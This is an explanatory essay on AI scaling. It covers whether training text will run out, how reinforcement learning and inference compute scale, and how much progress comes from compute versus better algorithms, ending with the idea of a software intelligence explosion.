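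Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam's comparison also converts ECI scores into task lengths, at about five points per doubling, so a ten-point error in the conversion could account for the rest. But both errors would have to be about as large as is plausible, and it seems more likely that real work is harder for AI than the benchmarks are.

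OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), is more favourable. It estimates that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures are compatible with Naam's only if task length is a poor guide to whether an agent will fail. If agents had the same chance of failing in every minute, an 80% success rate at 16 minutes would mean success on fewer than a fifth of two-hour tasks and about 4% of four-hour ones. OpenAI reports much higher success rates. Its agents seem to do some kinds of long tasks reliably but fail at short tasks of other kinds. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

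Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The data cover only a few months, and researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved. But if he is right, agents have recently made more progress on tasks they usually failed before and now complete about half the time than on tasks they can do without supervision. A company that can check the results cheaply gains a lot from the first kind of progress, but replacing the person who checks them requires the second.

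## Will training data run out?

Under the Chinchilla rule, a larger training run needs more text as well as more chips. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. If both trends continue, the largest runs will eventually need more text than people have published. Laboratories have several ways to delay this, but the public experiments on them are tiny compared with a frontier run.

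### How much text a large run needs

Combining C ≈ 6ND with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the number of training tokens, D, for a compute budget C:

D = √(20C/6)

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 41 trillion tokens. A run of 10^28 needs about 180 trillion, and one of 5 × 10^28 needs about 410 trillion.

The standard estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They started with the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index, at about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, this comes to about 510 trillion tokens. Much of that text is spam or duplicates, so they assumed that only 10% to 40% is good enough for training. They multiplied the remainder by two to five, because a model can usefully be trained on the same text more than once. The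 result is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The 300 trillion figure already includes repeated passes over the same text. At the middle of the quality range, only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text remain. Comparing a planned run with the 300 trillion and then adding further passes would count the repetition twice.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The ends of the interval give 3 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The tenfold range in the amount of text therefore produces a hundredfold range in compute, equal to nearly three years of growth at the recent rate. Villalobos's team expected developers to use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

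The first version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It put the supply at about 10 trillion tokens because the team assumed that about half of good training data had to come from books, papers and other curated sources. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, and that repeating data did little harm. The forecast moved from 2024 to 2028 because researchers had learned to use more of the existing text. In a more recent report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI keeps the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and still expects that public text could run out before 2030.

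The falling losses of 2026 are weak evidence against the forecast. Most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Under the rule, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 18 trillion tokens, so these models shouldn't have reached the limit yet.

### Why sparse models may need more

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Much of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them to process each token. In a model with 1:8 sparsity, an eighth of the parameters are active for each token. Compute depends only on the active parameters, so the model can have many more parameters in total for the same training budget.

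Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that this makes the data problem much worse. He cites measurements showing that the best use of a budget takes about three times as many tokens per active parameter at 1:8 sparsity as in an ordinary, dense model, and about six times as many at 1:32. A likely reason is that the inactive parameters still store knowledge, so the model loses less from being small and has more to gain from extra data. Nesov also starts from 40 tokens per parameter rather than 20, because Meta measured that ratio for its largest Llama 3 model. In trillions of tokens, the requirements are:

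| Training compute (FLOP) | Dense, 20 per parameter | 1:8 sparse, 120 per active parameter | 1:32 sparse, 240 per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 41 | 100 | 140 |
| 4 × 10^27 | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| 10^28 | 180 | 450 | 630 |
| 5 × 10^28 | 410 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

By Nesov's figures, the chips due in Abilene in 2026 could train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP. At 1:32 sparsity, that model would need more training data than the entire estimated stock.

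These amounts make the best use of compute, but a laboratory can train on less text. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a dense model trained on half the ideal amount needs only about a fifth more compute to reach the same loss, and one trained on a quarter needs about twice as much. Sparse models may behave differently, but a moderate shortage of text would probably require some extra chips and not prevent the training run.

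A severe shortage of text is harder to offset with compute. Suppose a laboratory has used all its text at the ideal ratio of data to parameters and puts any further compute into a larger dense model. Under the refitted scaling law, the first tenfold increase in compute removes about 28% of the reducible loss, the second 18% of what remains, and the third 10%. With enough fresh text, each would have removed 34%. The returns shrink because extra parameters can eliminate the loss due to a small model but not the loss due to limited data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the gains level off at the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling.

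The text would run out sooner if developers trained far beyond the Chinchilla ratio. Villalobos's team calculated that the stock would last until 2027 at five times that ratio and until 2025 at 100 times. The 2025 scenario doesn't seem to have happened. Nesov reports that two models from that year, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens respectively.

### Reading the same text again

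Repetition is the cheapest way round the limit. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, first presented in 2023, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on as many as 900 billion tokens, with varying amounts of repetition. For a fixed compute budget, up to four passes over the same data gave almost the same loss as fresh data. They fitted a formula in which each further pass is worth a little less:

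effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Lyu (2026) gives R* as about 15.4 in a set of lecture slides. At that value, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and 16 passes are worth 10.6 times, but the total can never exceed 16.4 times, however many passes are made.

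If there are 100 trillion tokens of good text, four passes almost cover the 410 trillion that a dense run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP needs, but fall far short of 1,400 trillion. Nesov considers training on the 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which, by the formula, is equivalent to training on about 980 trillion fresh ones. He doubts this would work well and thinks a laboratory would use the compute for something else, such as training on video.

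The formula also leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises particular passages and gets worse at predicting new ones. According to the formula, another pass can be useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that too much repetition raises the loss, especially in large models. The simplest version of their law treats repeated text as fresh and then adds a penalty:

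penalty = P × R × N/U

Here P is a fitted constant. In a more detailed version, which fits better, each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

They tested their law by using three formulas to allocate the same budget. The results below are for 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
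|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeated text as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Above a certain compute budget, a laboratory short of text should therefore train a larger model for fewer passes over the text. The comparison is a good one because each formula was used to choose a training run before anyone knew the result.

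Repeating data may be less harmful at the frontier than these experiments suggest. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had more than four parameters for every distinct token. A dense model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would have about 20 trillion parameters, or one for every five tokens in a stock of 100 trillion. If the simplest version of the law still held, each repeat would harm the larger model about a twentieth as much. Yan et al. (2026) also find that the number of harmless passes depends on the size and distribution of the data. Their paper, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, combines a mathematical analysis of a much simpler model with some tests on language models.

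Laboratories often repeat their best sources more than the rest of the training data, which can harm the model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* reports that repeating a moderately sized part of the data many times does more harm than repeating a large part a few times or a small part many times.

### Getting more from each pass

If compute is plentiful and text is scarce, the useful measure of a training method is the lowest loss it can reach on a fixed amount of text, however much compute it uses. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this measure, and so does Kim's team, which worked with a limit of 200 million tokens and no limit on compute.

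With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted. Kim's team fixed this by strengthening weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best value for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily towards a limit of 3.43 as they enlarged the model.

Next, they trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. Together, three models of 300 million parameters did better than the limit for a single model of any size. Averaging more and larger models gave the best result, and the team estimates that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it.

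Since the text a training run needs grows with the square root of compute, stretching the supply fivefold would allow a run with about 27 times as much compute. Villalobos's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repeating data, but the fivefold gain would add to that benefit because the ordinary method in Kim's comparison also repeats its data.

The estimate has large caveats. The main experiments used about 1/500,000 of the text that a frontier laboratory could collect, and the factor of 5.17 compares limits that would take infinite compute to reach. But Kim's team found that one 300-million-parameter model could learn from a group of eight models and keep 83% of the improvement, so customers wouldn't have to pay to run all eight. The team also got better results in mathematics from 4 billion tokens than the usual method got from 73 billion.

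### Text written by models

Models can write more text than people can. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model can only write what it has already learned, along with its mistakes.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied the worst case, in which each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, they reported that the output becomes more uniform and less realistic with every generation, an effect known as model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears on average once in a training set, and a model learns its frequency exactly. If that model generates a new training set of the same size, there is a 37% chance that the fact won't appear in it, in which case neither the next model nor its successors can learn it.

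Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, instead kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it. The errors stopped building up, and in a simple mathematical model they stayed below a fixed limit however many generations followed. Rare facts survive because the text that contains them is still in the training set.

The second experiment is closer to what laboratories do, since they have no reason to delete their archives. Collapse is therefore a poor argument that synthetic data can't work. But even without collapse, synthetic text may still be less useful than new human text, and Villalobos's team cite other studies in which training on it brought diminishing or even negative returns.

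Later evidence is more encouraging but still limited. In 2025 Kim's team trained a 300-million-parameter model to learn from another of the same design, and the student reached a lower loss than its teacher. So a model can improve by learning from one no larger than itself, at least for a single round at this small size. Epoch AI reports that frontier laboratories are widely believed to rely heavily on synthetic data, but gives no figure for how much human text such data can replace.

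Synthetic data works best where software can check it. If a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and two pass the test, those two contain something the model didn't reliably know. Villalobos's team cites AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. Reinforcement learning applies the same idea at a much larger scale. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and answers, from which it generated trillions of tokens during training. Much of this text is failed attempts, and generating and checking it takes extra compute. Essays and legal advice are harder to check, so the method may do little for them. Epoch AI suggests using other models to judge such work, but those models can make mistakes.

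### Images, video and private text

Images and video could add a lot of data, but nobody knows how to compare them with text. Villalobos's team counted each image and each second of video as about 30 tokens, which put the world's images at about 300 trillion tokens and its video at about 1,350 trillion. The team concluded that this extra data wouldn't prevent a shortage. Epoch AI later estimated that images, video and audio might increase the public stock tenfold or more, but warned that the figure depends on how they are converted into tokens.

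The larger doubt is whether training on video makes a model better at writing software or proving theorems. Villalobos's team cite research in which training on an equal mix of text and another kind of data improved results on both, but Epoch AI notes that models have remained worse at answering simple questions about images than questions about text. LeCun's argument for training on video is about a different kind of model.

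Companies can also buy text or use what their customers write. Fortune (2024) described AI companies making deals with Reddit and news publishers, and predicted pressure to use emails and text messages. Villalobos estimates that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. It would also seriously violate people's privacy, and rival companies own different parts of the text.

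Hiring people to write would be slower and far more expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying for a much smaller set of difficult problems with checkable answers could be worthwhile, because a model can use them to generate its own practice material.

### A wall, a rising price or better methods

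Tamay Besiroglu, one of Villalobos's co-authors, argued in 2024 that without enough data, "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore" (quoted by PBS). Nesov expects natural text to run out around 2029, so later increases in compute would improve pretraining less than those of the 2020s. In 2023, Dario Amodei put the chance of AI progress stalling for lack of data at 10%.

The evidence suggests that a shortage of text would make scaling less efficient rather than stop it, which is consistent with Besiroglu's word "efficiently". Companies can make up for missing text with larger models, repeated passes over the same data, groups of models or synthetic data, but all of these use more compute. The shortage would then raise the price of each useful token and reduce the return on each tenfold increase in compute. Laboratories have spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos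 and colleagues expect them to reverse that balance if data becomes the bottleneck.

The team also expects this spending to produce methods that learn more from less text, and thinks progress beyond 2030 will depend on them. Supporters of scaling can reply that these methods make chips more valuable, since most of them substitute compute for data. That is true, but a laboratory still has to discover the methods, and it may take a lot of compute to replace a little data. The Chinchilla curve assumes fresh text, so a company can't use it to predict how much its next tenfold increase in compute will improve a model once that text has run short. The largest of these public experiments on repetition used 900 billion tokens, less than 1% of the good text that Villalobos's estimates imply.

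## Scaling reinforcement learning and inference

OpenAI's models improved a great deal between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although their pretraining loss barely changed. During those years the company put more of its compute into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. It also put more into inference, the computation a model uses each time it answers. Other laboratories soon did the same.

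OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year. The best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, gained about 6 points a year.

Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the faster trend also includes other improvements, such as the better base models of 2026. GPT-4o and o1 make a cleaner comparison because they have almost the same pretraining loss. In late 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and the newest GPT-4o scored 129.4. At 6 points a year, that 13.3-point gain would have taken more than two years. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, came out two months after o1 and scored only 137.6.

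### How the two methods work

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical form of RL. The model writes 16 solutions to the same mathematics problem, and a program checks each final answer. A right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. The training program compares each score with the average for that problem. If four of the 16 are right, the average is −0.5, so each right solution is 1.5 above it and each wrong one 0.5 below. The training program makes the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard.

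Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write out a solution for the model to copy, but a program has to be able to check the answer. It also takes a lot of compute. A solution can run to about 14,000 tokens and receives a single score, whereas pretraining gives the model a correct answer to learn from at every token. Most of the hardware is used to generate attempts. Khatri's team used 64 of 80 chips for this in most experiments and the other 16 to update the model.

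The other method uses compute after training. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. A chain 30 times as long takes about 30 times the compute. A company can also run many attempts or agents in parallel. This method works well with RL, which trains a model to make good use of a longer chain.

### Ord's objection

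Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL scales very badly. His main evidence was OpenAI's chart for o1, which has one panel for RL compute and one for inference compute, each covering roughly a hundredfold range. Over that range, longer reasoning raised the model's accuracy on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since both lines are roughly straight on a logarithmic axis and the RL line is about half as steep, Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. (The percentages give about 4,300 times, but the chart's horizontal axis has no numbers, so it can't be read that precisely.) A later OpenAI chart for o3 fits the estimate fairly well, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

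He also argued that much of the benefit of RL comes from longer reasoning. In an early comparison, RL improved a model somewhat at a fixed answer length, but letting it use about 30 times as many tokens produced a larger gain. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every query, whereas the cost of training is spread across all of them. A billion-dollar training run costs a dollar per query over a billion queries and ten cents over ten billion.

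RL at first seemed to need little compute because laboratories had been doing so little of it. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 ECI points above V3, the model it was built from. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL for a sister model, R1-Zero, took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, doing ten times as much raises total training compute by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its competitors were not far behind.

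He estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much RL compute. That figure is the product of several rough ratios, so it could be wrong by orders of magnitude. But if a laboratory already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, even a thousandfold increase in RL would take about four years at the recent growth rate of training compute.

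### How long the cost lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is the most direct reply to Ord. It concedes that RL gains come largely through longer outputs, and that when a model can already do a task, extra inference is often a better use of compute than extra RL. But it points out that RL lets a model do some tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference.

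Its main objection is that the cost of a given ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold per year. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, the cost of a given ability falls very roughly five to tenfold per year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

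Cheaper chips, more concise reasoning and distillation each explain part of this fall. With distillation, a laboratory can pay once for its best model to write long chains of reasoning, then serve customers with a smaller model trained on them. This turns some of the recurring cost Ord describes back into a training cost. However, heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and below some size a model is probably too small to be a capable agent.

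This is a good answer to the worry that today's abilities will stay expensive, but a weaker one to the worry that each new ability will need still more inference. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. If each year's best model needed ten times as much inference as the last and the price of inference fell tenfold, using the best model would never get cheaper. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects the price of frontier models to rise for long agent tasks if current trends continue, while small models keep getting better.

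Costs also rise because people give models larger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this is different from spending more on the same job, and that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on unsustainable inference spending. A week of engineering work should take more tokens than a ten-minute bug fix, just as it takes a person longer. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Epoch AI cites, adds that even a high initial cost has to be compared with the cost of paying a human. By that standard, an agent can use a hundred times as many tokens as its predecessor and still cost less than a person doing the same work.

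Epoch AI is also right that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, since it comes from a few points on charts that OpenAI published without a scale. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a tiny part of its budget. In Khatri's experiments, accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with a better method as with an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

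### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri's team wanted to predict the results of RL as reliably as scaling laws predict pretraining loss. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested its accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems they had kept out of training. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is accuracy after using C units of RL compute, and R₀ is accuracy at the start. A is the accuracy ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises. B was about 1.7 for the longest run. At that value, a model makes 2% of its eventual gain by a tenth of C_mid and 98% by ten times C_mid.

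In pretraining, every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. On this RL curve, almost all the improvement comes within a hundredfold range of compute, and another tenfold increase adds almost nothing. The upper part of the S-curve is also close to a power law, but its exponent is about ten times that of pretraining, so the model gets near its ceiling much sooner.

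The choice of formula matters for planning because overestimating the gains from more compute can lead a laboratory to overspend. Khatri's team fitted a power law and an S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The power law predicted that accuracy would eventually reach 100%, or 74% if the fit left out more of the early data. The S-curve predicted 64.5%, and the run levelled off at about 65%.

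But the ceiling depends on the model, the method and the set of problems. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and allowing longer reasoning also raised it. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. The long run also repeated the same mathematics problems, whereas a frontier laboratory can keep adding new ones. RL at a laboratory may therefore follow a series of S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last.

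*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, a straight line on a logarithmic axis. They fitted both to two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The two formulas are almost identical over short ranges, so doubling the compute is a weak test of which fits better. The same caution applies to the straight-line gains Meta reported for its Muse Spark model.

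Cheng and colleagues examined whether RL teaches a model new ways of reasoning or makes it use existing ones more often. They compared models' success rates on the first attempt and within 1,024 attempts. Most often, and especially in mathematics, RL raised the first-attempt rate but lowered the 1,024-attempt rate, so the trained model was more reliable but could solve fewer problems in total. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, RL raised the first-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt rate from 34% to 51%.

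Their explanation is that RL changes how often a model uses each of the strategies it learned earlier. This can make a rare strategy common enough to solve new problems, or suppress one that other problems needed. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though 16 attempts could easily miss a rare one. If the explanation is right, a better base model gives RL more useful strategies to draw on, which fits the larger model's higher ceiling. RL would then add to further progress in pretraining but also depend on it.

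### Many agents at once

A company can also use more compute for inference by running several copies of a model together. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and Anthropic's research tool both worked this way by August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute per answer, and ECI scores give a rough measure of the benefit. The Pro version led by less than half a point for o3 and GPT-5, by about two points for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and by three points for GPT-5.5, which is about 11 weeks of progress at the recent rate. These gaps are close to the margin of error, but they aren't shrinking.

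The simplest form of parallel work is to make many independent attempts and check them all. If each has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one works, and 500 give over 99%. More attempts help most with problems a model can already solve occasionally. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the base model solved only 34% of the BoxNet puzzles. It would have solved practically all of them if each had given it the same 3.8% chance, but it had almost no chance on many of those it missed.

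Ramez Naam argues that the same is broadly true of agents that cooperate. Extra agents, he says, finish work faster but help much less with solving harder problems. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling it takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. He finds that in the clearest evidence from larger teams, returns are worse than in either case, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same small gain or a shrinking one. He also says there is less experimental data than he would like.

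The best-known counterexample is from September 2026, when OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. That is about a century of work for a single agent. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. He's right, and OpenAI could measure this by giving the same model the same problem with 100 agents and then 1,000. Until it does, the result is strong evidence that the model is very capable, but weak evidence about how much the agents beyond the first 100 added.

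Naam's pessimism may not apply to newer systems. Early teams of agents mostly relied on elaborate instructions, but OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* suggests this could become a new way to turn compute into performance, "at least up to a point". Noam Brown, who works on agent swarms at OpenAI, called the behaviour very difficult to train, and the newsletter warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink.

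Supply is unlikely to be the first limit on experiments of this size. A report in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once, enough for at least 3,300 swarms like OpenAI's. The structure of the work is a harder limit, because if a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that research forecasts need to account for how much effort a field can use at once, as well as how much is available.

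### Extension or exhaustion

Reinforcement learning and inference have extended the scaling strategy. OpenAI's score rose by about 11 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 a year later, while pretraining loss changed little. Better methods and training tasks also contributed, but a prediction in 2024 that progress would stop because pretraining had stalled would have been badly wrong.

Part of that gain can't be repeated, because a laboratory can raise RL from a trivial share of its training compute to a large one only once. In October 2025, Ord thought the gains that needed little extra compute were nearly over. Over the next eight months, the top ECI score rose by about 12 points, faster than the trend. That counts against an early slowdown, but not necessarily against his view of RL, because OpenAI's pretraining loss also started falling quickly in February 2026. The renewed progress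 in pretraining may have compensated for weaker returns from RL, or made RL more productive.

On current evidence, adding compute alone achieves less in RL than in pretraining. Once a model's performance nears its ceiling, the laboratory needs a better base model, new problems or a better method before more RL is worth paying for. Inference has no comparable ceiling on spending, but its cost recurs with every use, so a company can spend heavily only where the answers are valuable enough to cover it.

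## How much progress comes from compute and how much from ideas

A laboratory can build a better model by using more compute or by getting more out of the compute it has. To put the two on one scale, researchers multiply them:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is set to 1 for the methods of a base year. A later method that gets the same result with a third of the compute has an efficiency of 3.

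Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. A year later it trains another with five times as much compute, in line with the recent growth of frontier training runs, and with methods that are three times as efficient. Its effective compute has grown 15-fold, so the new model should be about as good as one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on the old methods. Because the two factors multiply, we use logarithms to find their shares. Compute contributed log 5 / log 15, or 59%, of the year's progress, and better methods contributed 41%.

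Outsiders can estimate the fivefold growth in compute fairly well. The threefold gain in efficiency is much less certain.

### Why the estimates differ

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

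In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores to estimate algorithmic progress at a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated that the compute needed to catch up with an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | What it measures | Methods' share of progress if compute grows fivefold |
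|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 (1.8 to 5.3) | Predicting text | about 40% (27% to 51%) |
| Ho and others, December 2025 | about 6 (1 to 50) | Benchmark scores | 53% (0% to 71%) |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 16 to 60 | Catching up with an existing capability | Not comparable |

Benchmark scores should show faster progress than text prediction, because they also reflect post-training and long reasoning. Catching up should be faster still, because a follower knows that the capability is possible, can copy published methods, and can distil a larger model that someone else paid to train. The first model to reach a capability is also rarely the cheapest one that could have done so. MIRI's figure therefore measures how fast an existing capability gets cheaper, which may be much faster than better methods advance the frontier.

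The range of 1 to 50 has a different cause. Compute and methods have improved together every year, so it is hard to tell from the record how much each contributed. The top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year while training compute grew about fivefold. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with unchanged methods, compute growth accounts for 7 of the 14, and methods must have become five times as efficient to account for the rest. If it adds 20 points, compute accounts for the whole rise and methods haven't improved at all. If it adds 6, methods must have improved more than 40-fold. These values are illustrative, but they show how much the estimate depends on the number of points gained from added compute, which nobody has measured well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some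 estimates by close to a factor of ten.

Epoch AI also thinks most of the progress might come from better data, which is what Patel and Han found in their small training runs. If so, "ideas" is a slightly misleading name for everything that isn't compute. Some of the gain would come from buying text, filtering it or having models write it, and the last two take compute.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

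A single number for efficiency assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing known innovations from small models and measuring how much compute each had saved. Together these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, while the 2024 estimate implied a gain of tens of thousands of times over the same years.

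Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, the design behind current language models. Researchers began making this change around 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so most of it doesn't appear in tests on small models.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on Gundlach's paper, suggests that the Chinchilla correction may be another example. It may have taken until 2022 because the mistake cost little until training runs became huge. The refitted Chinchilla formula supports this. Suppose a laboratory started from Gopher and followed the earlier advice, under which model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. The table shows how many times more compute it would need than a laboratory that divided its budget optimally:

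| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute needed, relative to the best allocation |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 | 1.06 times |
| 5 × 10^23 (Gopher) | 2.0 times |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6.7 times |

The correction is the same in every row, but it hardly helps at the smallest scale and helps a great deal at the largest.

It is hard to say how much credit ideas deserve, because the correction would have saved very little without the larger budget, and much of that budget would have been wasted without the correction. A Shapley value analysis can divide the credit by averaging what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the 2024 study, used this method and credited 60% to 95% of the gains to more compute and training data, and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't predict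 what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Finding the best methods may also require large experiments. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a team at the University of Chicago's XLab describes the team's literature review and small tests. The team found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances. A laboratory with excellent researchers but few chips might therefore discard a valuable method because it looked useless in every test they could run.

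### Davidson's reply

The dispute matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, even though the supply of chips hardly grows. Whether this happens depends in many models on a ratio called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and diminishing returns slow it down if r is below 1. Methods that help only at scale make r look too high, because some of the measured efficiency gain came from growth in compute that would no longer be happening.

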